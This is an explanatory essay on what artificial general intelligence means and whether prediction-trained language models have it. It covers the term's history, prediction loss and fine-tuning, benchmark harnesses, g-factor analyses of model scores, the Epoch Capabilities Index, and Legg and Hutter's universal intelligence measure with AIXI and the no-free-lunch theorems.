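# What general intelligence means for AI, and whether models trained to predict have it

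## Intelligence, generality and how prediction-trained models are made

General intelligence is broad competence across many kinds of cognitive task, such as arguing a case, planning a journey, proving a theorem and learning an unfamiliar game. A machine that has it is called an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Researchers have disagreed for decades about what counts as AGI. Since September 2026, when the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, they have also disagreed about whether it already exists. The systems in dispute are mostly language models, which are trained mainly to predict the next piece of a text. The disagreement is therefore partly about the definition of AGI and partly about what that kind of training can produce.

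### Narrow and general competence

A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person but does almost nothing else. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played only chess. AlphaZero, a later Google program, reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi. *AI as IA* (2025), a paper on using AI to enhance human thinking, classes both Deep Blue and AlphaZero as narrow, but Deep Blue as narrower. This seems right, and it means that generality comes in degrees.

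General intelligence probably has no highest degree. Humans are the usual standard for it, but their abilities are uneven. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, describes AGI as the ability to perform any intellectual task that a human can, but concedes that very few humans are equally good at everything. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further and denies that general intelligence exists in either machines or people. She argues that abilities trade off against each other. Young children, for example, learn fast because their minds change fast, but this also makes them bad at planning. This is a good argument against a single all-purpose faculty, but a weaker one against the modest claim that one system can handle many more kinds of task than another.

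Breadth is also separate from skill. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, points out that calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. Many introductions lose this distinction by ranking all AI on a single scale. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), for example, sorts AI into narrow, general and superintelligent kinds. Such a scale has no obvious place for a system that is broad but mediocre, or for one that beats every mathematician but cannot reliably order groceries.

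### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about war. Gubrud used the phrase for systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can pick up general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace people in nearly any industrial or military operation. He feared a war machine that could run itself. Few AI researchers noticed the phrase.

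It entered the field separately, around 2002. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities, and their working title, "Real AI", looked likely to start a fight. As Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The book came out under that title in 2005. The obvious competitor was "strong AI", but this implied that existing programs were weak, an odd thing to call Deep Blue, and philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. The new name also echoed the g factor, the statistical factor that accounts for the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests. (An article in Science News, *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general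 intelligence remains murky*, dates the term to the mid-20th century. The ambition is that old. The article cites no document that contains the phrase.)

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that the term "AGI" spread because it appealed to researchers who thought projects such as Deep Blue had narrowed the field to single tasks. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, heard it as an insult to everyone else, and she notes that some of the "narrow" work on games later helped advance the whole field. Companies then adopted the term and changed what it meant. According to Science News, early definitions included physical jobs such as fixing a car, but as robotics lagged, they were narrowed to what a person can do at a computer, and then to the economically valuable part of that. In *The Myth of AGI*, published by Tech Policy Press, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender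 argue that the definitions mostly suit the financial arrangements of whoever offers them. Their strongest example is a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profit. A profit target in a contract is not a scientific definition of intelligence, but the example shows why the claim "this system is AGI" conveys very little until the speaker names a definition.

### Definition, evidence and verdict

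People confuse three questions about general intelligence: what it is, what would count as evidence of it, and whether a particular system has it. The first is partly a matter of decision, since people can define the term differently. The second is a matter of measurement, because once the term is defined, some tests track it and others do not. The third is a matter of fact, but only once the first two are settled.

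ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) made of small puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, wants to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. A reader can therefore accept every score on the leaderboard and still reject the claim that a system is AGI. It is also a mistake to claim AGI without stating the criteria. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, a research association, examined the September statements and found that neither executive had specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

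General intelligence is also distinct from consciousness, autonomy and superintelligence. Consciousness is having experiences, which Gubrud's definition already left out as irrelevant to the work. Autonomy is acting for long stretches without human direction. OpenAI's charter includes it in its definition of AGI, but a broadly competent system could in principle act only when asked. Superintelligence is ability far above the human level, which is a matter of how well a system performs rather than how wide a range of tasks it can do.

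### Training a model to predict

A generative model learns the patterns in a body of data and can produce new examples like it. For a language model, that data is an enormous amount of text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps a hundred thousand.

The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes the sequence of tokens so far and gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, with all the probabilities adding up to 1. Before training, the weights are random, so the probabilities are useless.

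Training compares these probabilities with real text. At each position the software looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and converts it into a cost in bits, −log₂ p. If the true token had probability 1/2, the cost is 1 bit. If it had probability 1/4, the cost is 2 bits; at 1/1024 it is 10. Logarithms are convenient because probabilities along a passage multiply while costs add: 1/2 times 1/4 is 1/8, and 1 bit plus 2 bits is 3 bits. The prediction loss is the average cost over N tokens:

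loss = −(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ p_N) / N

For the two tokens above, the loss is (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5 bits. Perplexity re-expresses the same quantity as a number of equally likely options:

perplexity = 2^loss

Here the perplexity is 2^1.5, or about 2.8, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A model that always gave four tokens, including the correct one, a probability of 1/4 each would have a loss of 2 bits and a perplexity of 4.

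A model minimises this loss on average by assigning each possible next token its true probability. Suppose that in some context one token follows three times in four and another follows the rest of the time. A model that gives them probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 has an average loss of 0.81 bits. Even odds give a loss of 1 bit. Probabilities of 99% and 1% give about 1.67 bits, because the loss is very high when the second token appears. Training therefore pushes the model towards calibrated probabilities rather than a single favourite answer. However good the model becomes, its loss cannot reach zero on text that is partly unpredictable.

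The model learns through adjustments to its weights. For each weight, backpropagation calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. The software then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with the next batch of text, for up to trillions of tokens. Nobody enters rules of grammar or the date of a battle by hand, so if the weights contain anything that amounts to knowledge of either, it is there because it made some text easier to predict.

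Laboratories closely track the loss on text that they keep out of training. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss on its own private code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 later. If the loss was computed with natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity (e^loss) fell from about 2.7 options to about 2.1. This drop is more significant than it looks because much of any program is nearly determined by the code before it, so further gains have to come from the tokens that are hard to predict. Figures from different companies can't be compared, since each company measures loss on its own code.

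The model's weights stay fixed while it generates text. The software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text to draw the next token. Because the draws are random, the same model can give different answers to the same question. A setting called temperature either shifts probability towards the most likely token or makes the probabilities more even.

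Image generators often use another kind of prediction, called diffusion. In training, software adds random noise to real pictures, and the model learns to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise and gradually subtracts the noise the model estimates, usually guided by a written description.

### What developers add afterwards

A model trained only to predict the next token, called a base model, continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may well produce more questions, because many documents are lists of questions. Instruction tuning fixes most of this. Developers train the model further, with the same loss, on examples of requests with good responses.

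Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce outputs that score well, so it doesn't need a "true next token" to imitate. The model generates a whole answer or a long series of actions. A person, a second model that imitates people's judgements, or an automatic check such as running the code then scores the result, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more probable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at Anthropic, credits this stage of the company's training with teaching models to solve science problems, write code, and behave as helpful and honest assistants.

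Reinforcement learning can lead models to reason at length before answering. A standard language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so writing out its working gives it more computation for a hard problem and a place to keep intermediate results. When the model is scored on whether its final answers are correct, training tends to favour working that leads to correct answers.

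If these later stages matter a lot, "it only predicts the next word" is a poor description of a finished model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives most of the credit to prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he writes that the other methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor (or, equivalently, a compressor). Yet in Kaplan's figures, as The Rupture Brief reports them, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have the same prediction loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, a gap that prediction loss cannot explain.

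Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), found a similar pattern in reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. When he held the base model's perplexity constant, ability still rose over time at 52% of the overall pace for such models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. He is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* provides looser evidence. The best score on Epoch's index of many benchmarks began to climb almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning came in, though OpenAI did not release o1 until that September.

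These comparisons show that a finished model's ability can't be inferred from its prediction loss. They don't refute Pachocki, because none of them involves a model that skipped prediction training, and reinforcement learning on a base model needs outputs that are already good enough to earn some reward.

### The model and the system

A model on its own turns a sequence of tokens into probabilities. It cannot open a file or run a search without a harness, the software around the model that gives it memory, tools and repeated chances to act. The harness gives the model a description of the situation, carries out any action specified in the model's output, and returns the result to the model.

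Harness design can greatly change a model's score. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the benchmark until the company changed two settings. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available from turn to turn, and the other condensed the history as it grew long. With the new settings, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

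The successor model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) with the foundation's standard harness, and 99.9% with one that preserved OpenAI's reasoning state between requests. The title of a news report, Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026), overstates the harness's role. The change of harness accounts for the 37-point difference, but no harness can solve the tasks without a model. Both scores measure a model and harness together, since even the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The lower score is fairer for comparing models from different companies, because they all run in the same harness, while the higher one is closer to what the model can do with software built to suit it.

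The same care applies when a company has several models. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, appeared within days of the claims about Astra. The AGI Society points out that a stronger internal model produced the proof, and that Astra formalized and verified it.

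## General intelligence as what test scores have in common

Psychologists defined general intelligence by the correlation between test scores rather than by breadth. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests looked unrelated. He proposed that a single underlying variable, g, explained this. The pattern has held up. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews evidence that correlations between cognitive tests are overwhelmingly positive across populations and cultures, and that test batteries researchers built independently yield g factors that correlate with each other above 0.95.

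The same calculation works on AI if we treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Models that do better at mathematics also tend to do better at coding and general knowledge, but it is much less clear what follows from this.

### Extracting the factor

The calculation starts from a table with a row for each test-taker and a column for each test. The analyst rescales every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counts for more because its scores are more spread out, and then computes the correlation between each pair of tests. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the rescaled scores that varies most across test-takers, given that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Its variance is the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations. Each test contributes a variance of 1, so dividing this eigenvalue by the number of tests gives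 the component's share of the total variance.

Suppose there are five tests and every pair correlates at 0.8. The tests are interchangeable, so they all get the same weight, and the result is:

first eigenvalue = 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2

share of variance = 4.2 / 5 = 84%

The 1 is a test's correlation with itself, and the 4 × 0.8 comes from its correlations with the other four. The remaining 16% of the variance is split evenly among the other four components. The baseline is 20%, which is the first component's share when the tests are uncorrelated. Correlations of 0.4 would give 52%, near the middle of the 40% to 60% that Krakauer gives as typical for people.

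Factor analysis is closely related to this method, but it first separates the variance that tests share from the variance specific to each test. Researchers often report a factor's size as a percentage of the shared variance only, so percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

### A summary or a cause

g summarizes a person's test scores as a weighted average, and it is useful because it predicts school and job performance. Researchers dispute whether it also corresponds to anything in the mind or brain. Spearman thought of it as "mental energy", while Arthur Jensen, a later defender, suggested processing speed or neural efficiency.

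Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests can correlate without a single common cause. In his sampling theory, the mind has many small elements, each test draws on a large sample of them, and tests correlate because their samples overlap. If there are 1,000 independent elements and each test draws on a random 800, two tests share about 640, and their correlation is about 640/800, or 0.8. Five such tests give the same correlations as in the example above, and the same 84%, although no element is more important than any other.

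In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism, which explains the correlations by how abilities develop. Abilities start out separate but help each other grow. A child who reads well picks up more vocabulary and can follow written arithmetic problems, which makes further learning easier. After some years the scores correlate, and g is a result of that growth rather than its cause.

All three theories predict positive correlations, so we can't tell them apart from correlations alone. Each theory has a plausible version for language models: a common cause such as size, overlapping skills (almost every benchmark requires reading a question and following a format), and skills that help each other during training. Experiments could separate these explanations more easily in models than in people, because developers can train the same model twice with one factor changed.

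### Models as test-takers

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published the best-known early study in 2024, analyzing the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks. They found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance. According to Krakauer, they still preferred the word "achievement" to "intelligence", because the scores resembled crystallized intelligence (what someone has learned) and gave little evidence of fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems).

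Krakauer's study covers 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the scores are missing. For 19 models, he had complete results on five benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variance in these results, far more than is usual for people.

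He also argues that the factor has since weakened. On four of the benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. The last group has only four models, though, and four models can produce at most three components, so even random scores would put at least a third of the variance in the first one, and usually much more. His better evidence is a fall from 92% to 77% on all five benchmarks between early 2024 and September 2024, but each group in that comparison has only seven models.

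Krakauer also sees trade-offs between abilities. When he subtracted the first component, seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks became negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the subtraction itself creates negative correlations. The five-test example has no trade-offs, yet removing the first component leaves every pair correlated at exactly −0.25. It is more interesting that competition mathematics stayed positively correlated with graduate science (0.59), and school arithmetic with coding (0.53), because this hints at two smaller clusters beneath the general factor.

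Newer data show no collapse. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard. It had complete scores on 12 benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning-effort setting. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, and a standard check against random data supported only one factor. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that, in a different collection of results, the first factor accounted for almost 70% of the variance and up to three factors were above chance.

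Benchmark scores do seem to have some structure beyond the first factor. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures on more than 4,000 open models and chose a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Zhu tried to predict scores on benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use from scores on the other benchmarks. A simple average accounted for 77% of the variance and a three-factor summary for 81%, but the average did slightly better under some statistical methods.

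### From a common factor to general intelligence

Part of the common factor comes from when models were released. Later models generally score higher across benchmarks than earlier ones, which makes any two benchmarks correlate. When Krakauer removed the time trend from each benchmark, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu's similar correction lowered the first factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for that drop runs from −5 to 33 points, so its true size is very uncertain. These corrections may also remove too much, because newer models really are more capable and removing the time trend removes some of that difference.

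Model size is another possible explanation. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for the number of weights in a model. If he is right, the factor has a cause, though a mundane one. According to Zhu, Kearns found that removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

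Shared training data and deliberate optimisation are harder to correct for. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so they have many of the same strengths. Laboratories also know which benchmarks people watch, and a company that tunes its models for all of them will raise all the scores together. The samples are also smaller than they look. Hardy and colleagues point out that many leaderboard entries are modified copies of a few base models, so they are not independent test-takers.

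All of this counts against g as a single cause inside the models, but much less against g as a summary of their test scores, since the correlations are real whatever produced them.

A factor describes only differences between models, which is the bigger problem for claims about AGI. If every model fails a task, their scores on it don't vary, so the task can't affect the factor, which therefore can't reveal the shared weakness. Models that were all mediocre could still have a factor that explained 90% of the variance in their scores, as long as the better ones were better at everything.

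Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, confirmed a strong general factor across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, but also found weaknesses when they gave ten models versions of three tests that psychologists use on people. The top models matched or beat human volunteers when the tests were in text, but their scores often fell sharply when the tests used images. In a search for tokens hidden in boxes, with a record of past moves provided, GPT-5 scored 0.63 from images alone and 0.99 when the same images came with text that added no new information. People's scores did not differ significantly between formats. Newer models may do better than these 2025 ones, but correlations among ordinary benchmarks would not have predicted the models' gap between text and images.

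### What a benchmark has to show

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it claims to measure. Zhu cites Andrew Bean and colleagues' review of 445 AI benchmarks, only 53.4% of which came with any evidence of construct validity.

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what evidence shows that a test measures an ability. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three answers. On Denny Borsboom's causal account, the ability must exist and cause the differences in scores. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation and use of the scores. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl held that an ability gets its meaning from a network of predicted relations to tasks and other abilities, and that a test is valid if its scores fit the network.

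Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account for language models, because researchers know too little about the models' internals to meet Borsboom's demand. On Cronbach and Meehl's account, a benchmark for "reasoning" would begin with a theory. Its designers would list the tasks that make up reasoning, such as continuing sequences, drawing logical conclusions and planning, and predict how reasoning should relate to other abilities, such as working memory. They would write questions and check the predictions only after that. This seems a sensible standard, and the general factor meets it only in part. A theory of general intelligence predicts positive correlations between test scores, but so does Thomson's theory, and the yearly improvement of models would produce them too.

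### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-known attempt to put AI models on one scale of general capability. Benchmarks stop distinguishing between models as scores approach full marks, so an old model and a new one may have no useful test in common. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that, to get around this, the index links 41 benchmarks through models that took more than one of them. If one model took an easy test and a medium one, and another took the medium test and a hard one, the medium test connects all three tests.

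The formula comes from item response theory, which statisticians developed to compare students who sat different exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the score changes around that point, so a steep benchmark separates similar models well, but only over a narrow range of capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, as examples. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

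Epoch's software first rescales benchmark scores so that random guessing counts as zero, and adjusts for known errors in the questions, as Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes. It then estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, using only these scores. The output is a range of plausible values for each model, which Epoch reports as an average with a 90% interval. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

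Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, against 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable within a week. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 rather than 169. A model's score can change even when the model does not, because Epoch refits the scale as results come in and has switched to a new statistical method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced that method to estimate uncertainty better. Scores also depend on small technical choices, such as the one named in the title of Tim H's (2026) post, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

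A single number is useful for ranking models that never took the same tests and for roughly predicting how a model will do on a benchmark it hasn't taken. By the formula, a model with an ECI of 174 should score about 91% on WeirdML and over 99% on ARC-AGI. Converting an ECI value into expected scores is the best way to read it, since the value is abstract on its own, as Epoch AI concedes.

The ECI is much less good for measuring how far apart models are. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum post, compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as going from 85 to 100. The claim that progress has doubled in speed therefore depends partly on how Epoch built the scale.

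The overall score also can't show whether a model has a specific skill, useful or dangerous. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but lost to it on software engineering, 164 to 167. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which reports on a rival index, ranks GPT-6.2 Astra behind Fable 5.2 overall but ahead of it on tests of 3D design and robotics.

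The ECI also isn't evidence that capability has only one dimension, because its formula assumes that. It would assign every model a number even if abilities were only weakly related. The assumption is especially doubtful when the scale includes people as well as models. *a four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index*, another forum post, notes that some tasks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single difficulty value fits both, and tries using four separate abilities instead.

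A high score also doesn't mean a model is good enough for a given job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

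## General intelligence as success in every possible environment

A g factor or a capability index depends on which tests someone chose. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter, a theorist at the same Swiss AI institute, tried to remove that choice by including every possible test. They condensed experts' definitions of intelligence into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) turns this definition into a formula that gives any agent a single score.

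Nobody can calculate the score, but the formula is worth understanding because much of the argument over whether general intelligence is possible depends on how the formula weights environments.

### The formula

An agent here is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, a dog or a person. An environment takes in the actions and returns observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the dollar won is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

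The universal intelligence of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter require this total to lie between 0 and 1, so that no environment dominates the sum just because its rewards are larger. The sum covers every computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a program could calculate. Legg and Hutter argue that this leaves out very little, since no known law of physics is uncomputable in this sense.

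K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. The results of a trillion coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. The program has to run on some fixed computer, called the reference machine, and choosing one is like choosing a programming language.

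There are infinitely many environments, so giving them all the same positive weight would make the total infinite. Legg and Hutter instead halve the weight for each extra bit of complexity. An environment whose shortest program is K bits long has weight 2^(−K), which is the probability of producing that program by flipping a coin for each bit.

Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple environments by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is the best. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers, but its next value is 58. Because 10 is the correct answer on intelligence tests, they treat a preference for simplicity as part of intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) discusses their definition but rejects the appeal to the razor.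 The preference may just be a good assumption about our universe, in which case it belongs in a theory of the world rather than in a definition of intelligence.

Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1024. Agent A earns the full reward in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one, and agent B does the reverse:

Υ(A) = 1/8 × 1 + 1/1024 × 0 = 0.125

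Υ(B) = 1/8 × 0 + 1/1024 × 1 ≈ 0.001

A scores 128 times as much as B, but B's environment isn't necessarily harder to succeed in. A complex environment can be easy, for example if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

The same arithmetic gives Deep Blue a very low score, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue is useless in the rest. Legg and Hutter argue that it would score lower than a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, since that learner can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere. They wanted this result, but they can't say where people would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses, and they suspect that some learning algorithms might do better than people across all environments.

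### The ideal predictor and the ideal agent

Ray Solomonoff worked out an ideal way to predict in the 1960s. Take every program whose output begins with the data so far, give each a weight of 2^(−length), and let them vote on what comes next. If only two programs remain, with lengths of 5 and 9 bits, their weights are 1/32 and 1/512. If they disagree about the next symbol, the shorter program's choice gets a probability of 16/17, or about 94%. Programs drop out as soon as the data contradict them. (Good prediction also makes good compression possible, which is why researchers study language models as compressors.)

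Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical rule that extends this from predicting to choosing actions. It keeps every program that could be the environment and agrees with the history so far, and weights these programs by length as before. It finds the course of action with the highest expected future reward across all of them, takes the first step, and recalculates after the next observation. AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence because it maximises the sum that defines the score.

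Neither Solomonoff's predictor nor AIXI can run on a real computer. To be sure of a string's complexity, we would have to rule out every program shorter than the best one we have found, and some of those run for a very long time without finishing. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which programs will eventually stop. We can keep finding shorter programs, but we can't in general prove that we have found the shortest. Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI have the same problem because they need the total weight of infinitely many programs, including ones that may never produce their next output. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter calls AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, but says it is more a theory or definition than an algorithm.

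A practical test therefore needs a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. Leonid Levin proposed one that adds a penalty for running time, so a program that never finishes can't count as simple. In the late 1990s, José Hernández-Orallo used Levin's measure to build the C-Test, a set of letter sequences like those in IQ tests but with a calculated complexity for each. "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" has a complexity of 12. It interleaves two sequences, one going backwards through the alphabet and the other skipping forwards, so the next letter is g.

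The C-Test only measures prediction, while Legg and Hutter's definition is about acting. In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an interactive version, in which the agent acts in small generated worlds that become more complex as it succeeds. The examiner can stop at any time and still have a score, though a longer test gives a better estimate. In a discouraging first trial in 2011, they and their colleagues gave a simplified version to people and to a basic reinforcement learning program, and the two scored about the same. Either the worlds were too simple to need much intelligence, or success in randomly generated worlds is not what people usually mean by intelligence.

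### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language, so a string's complexity depends on the reference machine. This often matters little, because any such machine can run a translator for any other. Changing the machine therefore changes a string's complexity by at most the length of a translator, however long the string. Similarly, the number of mistakes Solomonoff's predictor makes on a sequence that a program can generate is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity, so changing the machine can raise this limit only by a bounded amount.

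Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI and universal intelligence have no such protection. The two-environment example shows why. In a language that has the complex environment as a built-in command, that environment might take 3 bits and the simple one 10. Neither length has changed by more than 7 bits, but a 7-bit change multiplies or divides an environment's weight by 128, so agent B now beats agent A by as much as it lost before.

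Leike and Hutter's general proof starts from any policy that a program can carry out, such as doing nothing. They construct a reference machine that gives a very large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. Under these weights, doing nothing scores within any chosen margin of the maximum. An AIXI built on this machine also does nothing as long as it expects more than a tiny reward that way, so it never gets the evidence that would correct its assumption that deviating ends all reward. If the chosen policy is bad enough, this AIXI's score, measured with an ordinary reference machine, is arbitrarily close to the minimum. They conclude that universal intelligence, a measure Hutter helped invent, is "entirely subjective".

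Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that would exclude them. One proposal is to allow only machines that have short translators to and from a standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. This rule also excludes less than one might hope. For a margin of 1/1000, the rigged machine needs only about 10 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs, although the translator in the other direction has to include a description of the favoured policy. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a standard by ranking machines on how easily they simulate one another, but he found that no stable ranking exists.

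Test designers can reduce the problem without solving it. Each C-Test question, for example, has one answer that is much simpler than the alternatives, and a modest change of machine is unlikely to reverse that. The defence also seems good enough for lopsided comparisons, since a flexible learner will score higher than Deep Blue with any machine not designed around chess. But close rankings could easily depend on the machine. Choosing a machine, which is in effect choosing a programming language, amounts to deciding which environments matter most, so Legg and Hutter did not remove the choice of tests as they had intended.

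### No free lunch

Giving every possible problem the same weight, instead of favouring simple ones, makes learning pointless, because all methods then do equally well on average. David Wolpert proved this for learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, proved a similar result for optimisation in 1997. These results are called the no-free-lunch theorems.

For example, a learner might see the first three bits of a four-bit sequence and have to predict the last one. The 16 possible sequences form eight pairs whose members differ only in the last bit. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right about one sequence in each pair, so it gets 8 out of 16 whether it always continues the pattern or always predicts that the pattern will break.

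Some critics have argued from these theorems that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter correctly reply that the theorems weight all environments equally, while their own measure does not. If simple environments count for more, a learner that expects patterns to continue does better on average. But AIXI's superiority then depends entirely on the assumption about simplicity, since no learner is more general than any other without some assumption about which problems count.

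### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (February 2026) used the theorems to argue against AGI as a goal. The colleagues include Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist.

They argue that people are not general either. Evolution equipped us for the tasks that mattered to survival, such as walking and seeing, which feel easy to us but are hard for computers. It did not equip us for chess. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he is bad at the game compared with programs that are not especially hard to write. In their view, we feel general only because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

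Their other main argument is that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do better at those. Their main example is AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of proteins, and they argue that such a system should not also fold laundry.

The chess example is about skill rather than breadth, so losing to a computer doesn't make Carlsen's intelligence narrow. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) reports a similar reply from LeCun's critics, who point out that people are clearly generalists compared with calculators.

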